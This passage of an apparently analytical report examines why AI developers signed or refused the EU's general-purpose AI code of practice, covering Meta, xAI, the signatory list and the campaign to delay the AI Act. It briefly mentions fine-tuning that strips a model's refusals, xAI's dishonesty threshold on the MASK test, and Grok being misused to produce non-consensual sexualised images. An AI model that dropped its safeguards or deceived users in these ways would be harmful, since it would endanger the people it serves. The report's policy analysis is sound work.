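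Google criticised "the AI Act and Code" together, but refusing to sign would have freed it only from the code. Signing also did not oblige Google to stop objecting. It promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate", and to remain "an active voice" for rules that favour innovation.

### Microsoft, Amazon and smaller companies

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with companies. Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, confirmed the decision to sign on 31 July. CIO Dive (2025) quotes her as saying that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support the European AI ecosystem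 and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law". Her one reservation was that the Act was complex and needed simplifying.

Amazon's name appeared the next day among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Amazon is not known to have explained its decision publicly. A few weeks before the code came out, its cloud division had advertised similar credentials in AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025). Amazon had been among the first to join the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary EU pledges, and its cloud division was the first major provider to announce accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A reasonable guess is that Amazon signed the code to gain another credential that business customers value.

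Some smaller companies were more explicit about their reasons. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the German developer Aleph Alpha said it had helped shape the code, and it praised the code as proportionate. AMD (2025) announced on 20 August that its European laboratory, AMD Silo AI, had signed. It said "transparent and predictable operating environments" would help developers in Europe. Of all these statements, AMD's comes closest to naming legal certainty as a reason.

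### What signing added to existing practice

OpenAI and Anthropic presented the code as a continuation of what they were already doing. That is largely true of the safety chapter's structure, but less true of its details. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and updated it in April 2025. It also released system cards describing its major models' capabilities, the risks it had tested for and the limits of its knowledge, and it used a network of outside experts to test the models. Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

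| Subject | Practice in mid-2025 | What signing added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published one voluntarily | Prescribed contents, an unredacted copy for the AI Office, reassessment at least once a year |
| Reports on models | Each company decided what to publish and when | A Model Report to the AI Office before release |
| Outside testing | Companies invited testers at their own discretion | A duty to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions |
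| Harmful manipulation | None of the three frameworks set a threshold for it | Assessment of every model with systemic risk |
| Responsibility for risk | Each company organised this as it chose | Four defined responsibilities, with staff and money behind them |

The clearest new commitment is to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI has to do this as a signatory, even though its April 2025 update removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, less than two months after announcing that it would sign, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the code was the reason.

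The rules on internal responsibility also went beyond what the companies had developed themselves. The European Commission's study of Commitment 8 relates them to best practice in other safety-critical industries. One measure is to promote a "healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The study includes a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities, which suggests that companies could not comply just by renaming their existing arrangements.

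The larger change was that the AI Office could hold companies to their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their earlier frameworks voluntarily and could rewrite them without answering to a regulator. Signatories can still revise their frameworks, but they have to explain themselves to the office. By July 2026, OpenAI also had a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that this document builds on its Preparedness Framework and explains how its practices align with new legal requirements, including the code. The need for a second document suggests that the Preparedness Framework did not closely match the code.

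The safety frameworks also have little to do with the Copyright chapter. A developer that had spent years testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons might still have had to change how it handled complaints from authors.

### How well the explanations fit

Legal certainty and lighter scrutiny explain the widest range of signatures, including those of small companies with no model near the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission advertised "greater predictability" in its invitation to sign. In *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm William Fry thought the supposedly voluntary text had become close to "a baseline for proving compliance". If the regulator measures everyone against the code, a company that refuses to sign still has to study it and explain every departure from it.

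The AI Office's later behaviour fits this reading. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. Companies could not have known this in July 2025, but the Commission's request for a gap analysis had already suggested it.

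Signing was also easy to reverse, because the Commission let signatories withdraw at any time. A company unsure how strictly the AI Office would interpret the code could sign and leave later if it disliked the result. A company that refused could also sign later, because the Commission set no firm deadline, but in the meantime it had to prepare its own method of compliance.

No large company said publicly that it signed to get gentler treatment, so this explanation rests on incentives. Companies have an obvious reason to talk about trust instead. The US administration described the same incentives much more harshly, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Meta's refusal shows that companies had a choice, but the Commission had deliberately made signing more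 attractive.

The overlap with their existing safety frameworks explains why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could accept the code's demands. It explains less about why they signed, since the same frameworks would have helped them comply with the Act outside the code. The overlap also doesn't cover the Copyright chapter, which the companies had resisted most and where the drafters' concessions probably mattered more. Brando Benifei, the parliamentarian who had protested against the third draft, credited himself and his colleagues with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text. But IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* also quotes him as saying that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the code.

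A provider can sell in the EU without signing the code, provided it meets the Act's requirements, so access to the European market is a weak reason to choose the code over another way of obeying the law. The market does matter to these companies. OpenAI counted EU countries among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers, and Anthropic named the drug company Novo Nordisk and the European Parliament among the organisations using its models. Signing could bring goodwill, especially from public bodies deciding whose models to buy, and OpenAI's statement suggests that it had this in mind.

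Several companies clearly hoped to influence how the AI Office would interpret the code. Google and Anthropic both promised to work with the AI Office on keeping it adaptable, and Smith had specifically welcomed Microsoft's direct contact with the regulator. When the European Commission invited signatures, it gave some grounds for this hope by saying that the AI Office would review the code at least every two years and share any update with signatories for their consideration.

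The Signatory Taskforce, the main forum for such influence, was set up later, so no firm can have signed because of its exact powers. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most signatories joined. Members can comment on guidance documents, but the AI Office still holds its formal public consultations. The AI Office also promised to publish the list of members and summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality.

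At a meeting on 17 July 2026, for example, members could argue their case to the AI Office and hear its view directly, though the Office kept the final say. They discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes as provisions that let a company consider deploying unsafe models if its competitors start to do so. A broad reading would let one reckless developer loosen the limits for all the others. The AI Office said that companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards.

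### The official list

The Commission's public list of signatories changed little in the first nine months, then lost more than a quarter of its names before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

| Date of the copy | Full signatories | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First signatories announced on 1 August |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added |
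| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight names gone, AI Studio Delta added |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

Each copy of the list shows xAI separately because it signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's first list included large American companies, European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and many organisations that few people would associate with large AI models. By April 2026, re-inventa had replaced one of these, Re-AuditIA, on the Commission's list, and may be the same organisation under a new name.

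The eight names missing from the European Commission's copy of the list of 1 August 2026 are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. All are small organisations. The Commission has not published a reason and, as far as is known, neither have any of the eight. They may have withdrawn before enforcement began, as the code's terms allowed, or the Commission may have removed them to clean up the list. It had invited "potential future" providers to sign as well as existing ones, so some of the eight may never have had a general-purpose model on the market. If so, the Act's duties for models would not have applied to them.

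No large developer withdrew from the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were all still on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, after the AI Office had gained the power to fine them. The months before August 2026 would have been the obvious time to put pressure on the regulator by withdrawing.

The list is an imperfect record of who has signed. AMD Silo AI announced its signature in August 2025 but appears on none of the three copies from 2026. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, so a company can be bound by the code without appearing on the list, and a company whose name disappears has not necessarily withdrawn.

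## Meta's refusal, xAI's partial signature and the absent developers

Meta is the only large developer known to have publicly rejected the whole code. xAI accepted the safety chapter and turned down the other two. The large Chinese developers have not signed and, as far as is known, have not explained why. Meta's main complaint, that the code goes beyond the AI Act, is partly right. The company has since launched new AI products in the EU without signing.

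### Kaplan's statement

Meta announced its decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared and before the AI Board had approved it. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". As reported by Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he made three claims:

- the code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers";
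- it contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act";
- this overreach will "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build on it.

For the last claim, Kaplan cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, that had asked the Commission for a pause, according to the fuller text carried by the financial news service TheFly. He did not name any measure or uncertainty, so readers have to infer from the code which ones he meant.

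Meta's refusal probably surprised few people in Brussels. At a Meta event there on 4 February 2025, Kaplan had called the planned code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", Agence Europe reported. A month earlier, eight digital-sector lobby groups had argued that the draft added requirements the Act did not contain. The drafters later made several concessions, but Kaplan's view hardly changed.

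### Whether the code goes beyond the Act

Several measures require things that Articles 53 and 55 do not mention.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Independent evaluators before release and free access for them afterwards, with exceptions |
| Release decisions | Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No development, release or use unless the company finds the risks acceptable |
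| Future work | Documentation of the model | An outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting opt-outs | Safeguards against infringing output and a complaints procedure |

Kaplan's case is strongest on outside testing. Article 55 leaves open who carries out the evaluation. When the first draft appeared, the technology site The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for external audits and that only its preamble mentioned them. The preamble lists independent external testing as one option, alongside internal testing, to use "as appropriate", while the code makes it the default. The code also sets rules for after release that have no close equivalent in Article 55. Signatories must let outside evaluators study the model's reasoning traces, if it has any, and a version with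 the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

The condition on release is more debatable. A duty to mitigate risks would mean little if a company could judge a risk unacceptable and release the model anyway, so the condition is arguably already implicit in Article 55. But it also covers models still in development, while the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Defenders of the code can answer that, under the Act's preamble, providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and that the duty to notify the Commission can begin during training.

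The six-month outline goes further than the documentation duty in Article 53, which concerns the model as it exists. Under the Act, companies that join a code are expected to report regularly on how they implement it, but that is quite different from disclosing research plans.

The code's copyright commitments give Kaplan's argument less support. The law firm Slaughter and May says the safeguards against infringing output are aimed at the systems that other companies build on the model. Article 53 does not mention output, but it requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and such a policy could hardly ignore a model that reproduces long passages of a novel. The complaints procedure more clearly goes beyond the Act. Signatories must act on rights holders' complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, which the Act does not require.

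Kaplan was therefore right that the code contains duties missing from the Act, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration. Most of the additions are specific ways to meet the Act's general requirements. The Act also leaves room for them, because a code must cover "at least" the Act's obligations for models, as the European Parliament's research service notes (EPRS, 2025).

The Commission did not answer the charge directly. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said companies outside the code "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and might face more scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* quotes the Commission calling the code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark".

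The two halves of that phrase are in tension. If the code is truly voluntary, Meta can ignore anything in it that exceeds the Act. But if it is the benchmark for everyone, the extra duties could affect non-signatories too. The objection depends on how strictly the AI Office treats alternatives to the code, and nobody knew that in July 2025.

### Legal uncertainty and harm to Europe

The text also gives some support to the complaint about legal uncertainty. Many safety measures require the "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises whenever researchers improve their methods. Signatories must also interpret the chapter in light of its purpose and any guidance from the AI Office, including future guidance. A company could follow every copyright measure and still lose in court. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice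 for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter*, warn that following the code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights".

Refusing to sign removes little of this uncertainty. Article 55 itself refers to the state of the art, and copyright law binds Meta whether or not it signs. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) observed that the company would now have to work out its own way to comply, which brings further uncertainties.

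The prediction of harm to Europe is harder to test. The code allows smaller companies to report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Mistral, the European developer with the most at stake, signed. European companies that build on other firms' models have no duties under the code and benefit from the documentation that providers must give them.

If the rules hurt these companies, it will most likely be because American developers keep their models out of Europe. In July 2024, before the code existed, Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models. The Commission's guidelines make such exclusions a burden for European firms.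 If a developer clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

Kaplan's warning was therefore plausible, but Meta was partly predicting its own behaviour. Its earlier decision to withhold models also had more to do with data protection law than with the AI Act.

### What Meta had at stake in 2025

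Meta's main models in 2025, the Llama series, were open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers. Under the Safety and Security chapter, developers no longer have to protect a model against theft once its parameters are public, and a public download counts as a way of giving outside evaluators access.

In other respects, open release makes the chapter harder to comply with. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, in which someone retrains the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A company can block the attempt or filter the answers if the model is closed, but it can do neither with an open model, and it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Samwald and colleagues list keeping the parameters private at first as one possible safeguard. For a sufficiently dangerous model, it might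 be the only one that works.

Meta was also in disputes over copyright. Authors were suing it in California for training Llama on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on the training itself, mainly because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their books. French publishers and authors had also sued Meta in Paris in March. The code's copyright chapter would not have decided either case, but in its opening pages signatories "acknowledge" that EU copyright rests on prior consent unless an exception applies. That would be awkward to sign for a company defending its use of books without permission.

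Meta also had a poor relationship with European regulators, who had fined it €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring personal data to the United States, €798 million in 2024 over its Marketplace service, and €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Given this history, Meta might have doubted that signing would earn it much goodwill.

None of these interests clearly distinguishes Meta from the companies that signed. Google had received much larger EU fines over the years. OpenAI and Microsoft were also fighting copyright suits. Mistral and Google also published open-weight models, though Google kept its most capable models closed.

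A better explanation may be that Meta had less to gain from signing. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models to European businesses and public bodies, which value proof of compliance. Meta gave Llama away and earned nearly all its money from advertising. This is an inference from the companies' businesses, and Kaplan did not give it as a reason. It fits 2026 less well, since Meta now sells developers access to its models and charges for a version of its AI agent.

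### Open-source models and systemic risk

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the two documentation duties in Article 53 because other companies can learn much of what the documentation would contain from the published weights, architecture and usage information.

That reasoning fails for models with systemic risk. Publishing a model lets people inspect it, but it doesn't stop anyone from using it to plan a cyberattack, and it can make the danger harder to contain. The Act's preamble says that compliance may be harder to ensure once a model has been released as open source, and that openness alone is not enough to excuse a provider whose model carries systemic risk.

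Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, passed the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk well before the code was published. Meta put the model's training computation at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission from Meta, and the Commission's guidelines do not accept licences with such limits as free and open-source.

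In 2026 Meta moved to a new series called Muse and became less open. It released the first Muse Spark model in April without publishing the weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. In October it released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, again without saying whether it would publish the weights. It did publish the weights of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter Muse model.

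If Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, Meta owes the same documentation, risk assessment and incident reports under the EU AI Act whether it publishes the model's weights or keeps them private. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) states that Meta's choice over the weights "decides what it owes" under the Act, which would be true only if the model did not carry systemic risk. Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, and a model that matches the most advanced ones meets the Act's definition of systemic risk however much computation was used to train it. The same applies to Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

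The exemption could still matter for the small model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 30 billion parameters would therefore need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5.6 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

That is a lot of text for a model of this size. But Meta distilled the model (trained it to imitate a larger one), and the Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Meta would also need a licence free enough to qualify.

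### Meta signs the labelling code

On 28 July 2026, a year after rejecting the code for general-purpose AI models, Meta announced that it was signing a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling code supports Article 50 of the Act, which requires companies to make synthetic content recognisable. By the end of that week, nearly 200 organisations had signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026).

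According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, signatories must mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free tool that detects their own marks and deletes whatever users submit as soon as the check is over. Signatories must have a way to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027.

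Meta found this code easier to accept because the company had been labelling AI-generated content since 2024. Even so, its statement sounded much like the one Google made when signing the code for models. Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, warned that too many different labels could overwhelm people and add "regulatory complexity" for providers.

Refusing the labelling code would also have been more awkward than refusing the code for models. PPC Land points out that a provider that stays outside the labelling code may have to justify its own method to market surveillance authorities in different member states. For the duties on models, Meta answers only to the AI Office. Both codes are voluntary and promise signatories an easier way to show compliance, so Meta evidently objected to the content of the code for models rather than to this kind of regulation in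 principle.

Meta also resisted scrutiny by the US government. In June 2026 it was the last major American developer not submitting its models for US government review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those reviews did not concern EU copyright law or the scope of the AI Act, which suggests that Meta was also reluctant to let any government examine its models.

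### Muse reaches the EU

Meta launched its personal agent, also called Muse, in the EU on 7 December 2026, as announced in Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). The agent had launched in the United States on 8 September and in the UK in November. It can plan trips, fill in forms and draft emails, and it is supposed to ask for approval before sending a message or buying something. It runs on Muse Spark, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026).

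The three-month gap is weak evidence for Kaplan's claim that the rules would throttle deployment. Meta has not publicly blamed the delay on the AI Act, and an agent that reads people's email also raises questions under data protection and platform law. The UK, which does not apply the AI Act, got the agent only about two weeks before the EU. In *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, Clifton (2026) expected UK regulators to watch the launch carefully as well.

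Meta did not need the Commission's permission to launch the product. *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed in late November that Meta had told it about the launch, but that it did not approve the product. A company that builds its own model into a product and offers it in the EU also places the model on the market, and the duties apply immediately. The extra time until August 2027 covers the older Llama models but not the Muse series.

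Meta has not said publicly how it shows that it complies. It has not disclosed whether it prepared the gap analysis that the Commission suggested, whether outsiders tested Muse Spark or Muse Wonder for systemic risks, or whether it has notified the Commission that any Muse model passed the threshold. Most of the relevant documents would go to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can infer little about Meta's compliance from its silence.

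The AI Office is also not known to have treated Meta differently from signatories, despite Regnier's warning of more scrutiny. The Commission did act against Meta in 2026, but under other laws and for reasons that did not depend on its refusal to sign the code. In July it found provisionally that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In a competition case, it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while it investigates, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

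### The largest possible fine

Some reports of Meta's refusal overstated the fine it might face. The Act caps fines for model providers at 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year. Engadget mentioned up to 7%, but that ceiling applies to AI practices the Act bans, such as social scoring.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $6 billion:

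0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion

If the Commission fined Meta in 2027, it would base the maximum fine on the company's 2026 turnover. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 33% higher than a year earlier. If growth stayed at that rate all year, turnover would be about $267 billion and the maximum fine about $8 billion.

These are maximums, and a fine has to be proportionate to the breach. The Commission can't fine Meta for declining to sign. It would have to show that Meta broke the Act itself, for instance by failing to assess the risks of a Muse model or by giving the AI Office false information.

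### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. In a post on X it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were clear overreach.

xAI accepted the most demanding chapter and rejected the lightest, so the amount of work involved can't explain its choice. The choice is more consistent with Musk's politics. He had long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2024 he supported a Californian bill on the safety of large models that OpenAI and Meta opposed. xAI gave a specific reason for rejecting the copyright rules but none for rejecting the transparency rules.

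xAI could comply with the Act's transparency rules without the code by giving the AI Office and downstream companies the same facts in its own format. It has less freedom on copyright than its statement might suggest, because Article 53 itself requires providers to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. xAI doesn't have to promise that its crawlers will obey robots.txt, but it needs some other method that works about as well. Like other providers, it must also publish a summary of its training content, because that duty comes from the Act and a separate template, and no chapter of the code replaces it.

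xAI's public record on the chapter it did sign is uneven. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for that. On 20 August, three weeks after announcing its signature, it published a model card for Grok 4 and a Risk Management Framework.

The framework's treatment of loss of control did not fit the code well. Its main criterion was that xAI would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states in neutral conditions. For loss of control, the code requires risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A company may add measures of a model's tendencies, such as honesty, but they can't replace the tiers. The code requires signatories to publish only summaries, so xAI may have sent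 the AI Office something more complete. It may also have improved its framework later.

A more serious test came in January 2026, when users of X were able to make Grok produce sexualised images of women and children without their consent. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. The safety chapter, which xAI signed, lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples signatories must draw on when they look for systemic risks. Signing the chapter did not prevent a harm that it names, but the case doesn't prove that xAI broke its commitments. The investigation concerned X's duties as a platform, and a harm can be serious without being systemic in the AI Act's sense.

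### Chinese and other absent developers

As of September 2026, no large Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list of signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were all absent, as were Apple and Nvidia, which also develop models. The Commission does not explain absences, and none of these companies is known to have explained its own.

The duties apply to Chinese companies as they do to American ones, provided they place models on the EU market. In mid-2025, however, some of them had little to gain from signing. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives:

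6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the threshold for systemic risk, so the Act would not presume that V3 belonged in the upper group. DeepSeek also published the weights of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, under a very permissive licence. The Act exempts developers of such models from the documentation duties and from the requirement that foreign providers have a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The Copyright chapter would therefore still have mattered to DeepSeek, while the Safety and Security chapter would have been irrelevant and the Transparency chapter nearly so.

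This explanation works less well for companies that keep their best models closed, as Alibaba has done with its largest Qwen models. They can't use the exemption, so they owe the AI Office the same documentation as OpenAI or Google. The explanation will also work less well for open-weight developers as they train larger models, or if the Commission designates a model of theirs that is below the threshold.

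## The campaign to postpone the AI Act

Whether a company signed the code did not affect when its duties under the AI Act began. In the summer of 2025, companies, trade associations and several governments campaigned separately, under the slogan "stop the clock", for the EU to postpone duties that had not yet taken effect. The Commission refused in July. By early November it was considering some relief for high-risk AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models had started on time.

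### The companies' letter

On 3 July 2025, European business leaders sent an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and three of her colleagues, asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies, organised the letter and hosts the text. The requested pause covered both the duties for general-purpose models, then 30 days away, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. If the EU had granted it in full, the model duties would have started in August 2027 and the main high-risk duties in August 2028.

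The signers argued that companies could not prepare properly while guidelines and standards were unfinished and the code was unpublished. They also called EU rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and wanted to use the extra time to simplify them, which would have reopened the law's content as well as its timetable.

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative, which it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The firm has also invested in Mistral, as it announced in *Tripling down on Mistral AI*. It therefore had a financial interest in at least one company with duties for general-purpose AI models, though most signers had no such duties.

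Reports of how many signed the letter differ because the list kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) gives 44 chief executives, citing the Financial Times. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50. By July 2026 the initiative's page had 58 names, six of them associations or the initiative itself. Kaplan, explaining Meta's refusal to sign the code, counted Siemens among the companies behind the letter, but the list names Siemens Energy, a separate company.

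Smaller companies had published their own letter on 30 June. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, collected close to 30 signatures from founders and investors, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, argued that big companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff, while start-ups might move elsewhere or lose investors.

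### Users of AI and developers of models

A few of the companies behind the July letter develop models, such as Mistral for language, Black Forest Labs for images and ElevenLabs for speech. Most of the others mainly use AI or build products on other companies' models, so the high-risk rules mattered more to them. Those rules cover hiring, which concerns Personio because it sells software to personnel departments. They also cover credit checks on individuals, which concern a bank like BNP Paribas, and the pricing of life and health insurance, which concerns Axa. Philips makes medical devices, which can also fall under the rules.

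Hugo Weber, vice-president for corporate affairs at Mirakl, a French company that makes software for online marketplaces, said in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) that Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act. The company wanted to know when changing an AI system would give a "deployer", which merely uses the system, the duties of a provider. Weber also complained that regulators in 27 countries interpreted the Act differently. That is a problem for systems, which national authorities supervise, but hardly for models, which the AI Office supervises for the whole EU.

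Weber also worried that if OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic withdrew from Europe because of its rules, companies like Mirakl would lose access to the best models and fall behind competitors elsewhere. Users of AI therefore had an indirect interest in lenient rules for developers. But they also stood to lose from a delay to the model duties, which would have postponed the documentation that developers owe them.

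Meta and OpenAI had a more immediate interest in when the model rules took effect. A two-year pause would have let them sell new models in the EU until August 2027 without having to give the AI Office documentation, risk assessments or incident reports. The American companies mostly lobbied through their own channels. The trade association CCIA Europe told the Commission in early June that August was too soon for the model rules while the code was missing. Later that month it called for a temporary suspension "so long as the necessary standards are not available or delayed" (quoted in Stieffatre, *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). The US Chamber of Commerce also supported a delay, calling the Act's language too broad and its obligations unclear (Helzer and Torres, 2025, on the Chamber's website).

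The European letter supports Meta less than Kaplan implied when he cited it in rejecting the code. Its signers complained that the "much anticipated" code was late, but did not criticise its contents. Mistral signed both the letter and the code, and Black Forest Labs joined the code later.

### What the Commission refused

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the letter a day later, on 4 July, telling reporters that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said the Commission was legally bound to enforce the dates because Parliament and the Council had written them into the Act.

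The refusal was narrower than it sounded, because the Commission could not suspend the Act by itself but could propose an amendment, and Regnier did not rule that out. He said the Commission took the concerns of companies and governments "extremely seriously" and mentioned the simplification package planned for later in the year. He also said that signatories could discuss with the Commission when to start implementing the code, possibly at the end of 2025.

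Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* relayed a Euronews report that the Commission might offer signatories a grace period. Despite Regnier's statement, the year of leniency they received in August was close to a grace period, although it left the legal duties in place.

One reporter reminded Regnier that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Act, had told Politico that week that the standards would be ready in August, that she would decide then on a pause, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter pointed out that the standards were not due until the summer of 2026. Regnier gave no date for them and did not retract Virkkunen's remarks. If the standards were finished in mid-2026 and companies then had a year to comply, the high-risk duties could not start before mid-2027. Virkkunen's position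 therefore implied a delay of about a year, although her spokesperson ruled one out.

### Governments take up the idea

Governments had been discussing a pause for a month before the companies' letter. Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council until the end of June, had asked businesses how to simplify EU digital law. On 2 June it published a summary, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One idea was to postpone laws when tools such as standards were not available, copying the "stop-the-clock" mechanism from an earlier package on sustainability rules. Poland offered the list of ideas "for further analysis", not as its own proposal. In April it had held a round table with the Commission and 13 industry groups, including BusinessEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, so the idea reached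 ministers partly as a summary of what businesses wanted.

Ministers discussed a postponement on 6 June. Virkkunen told them that the EU should not rule out delaying parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late (Andrews, *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). Czechia proposed a two-year delay, and Germany was open to an extension (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*). Spain's minister, Óscar López, preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to a pause.

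| Government | Position | Would it have delayed the model duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia, June | Postpone everything not yet in force by two years | Yes |
| Poland, June | Postpone duties only where compliance tools are late | Yes, if the code was late |
| Germany, June | Open to an extension | Unclear |
| Sweden, June | Pause until common standards exist | Unclear |
| Spain, June | Simplify the rules but do not deregulate | No |
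| Denmark, October | Pause because high-risk standards are late | No |

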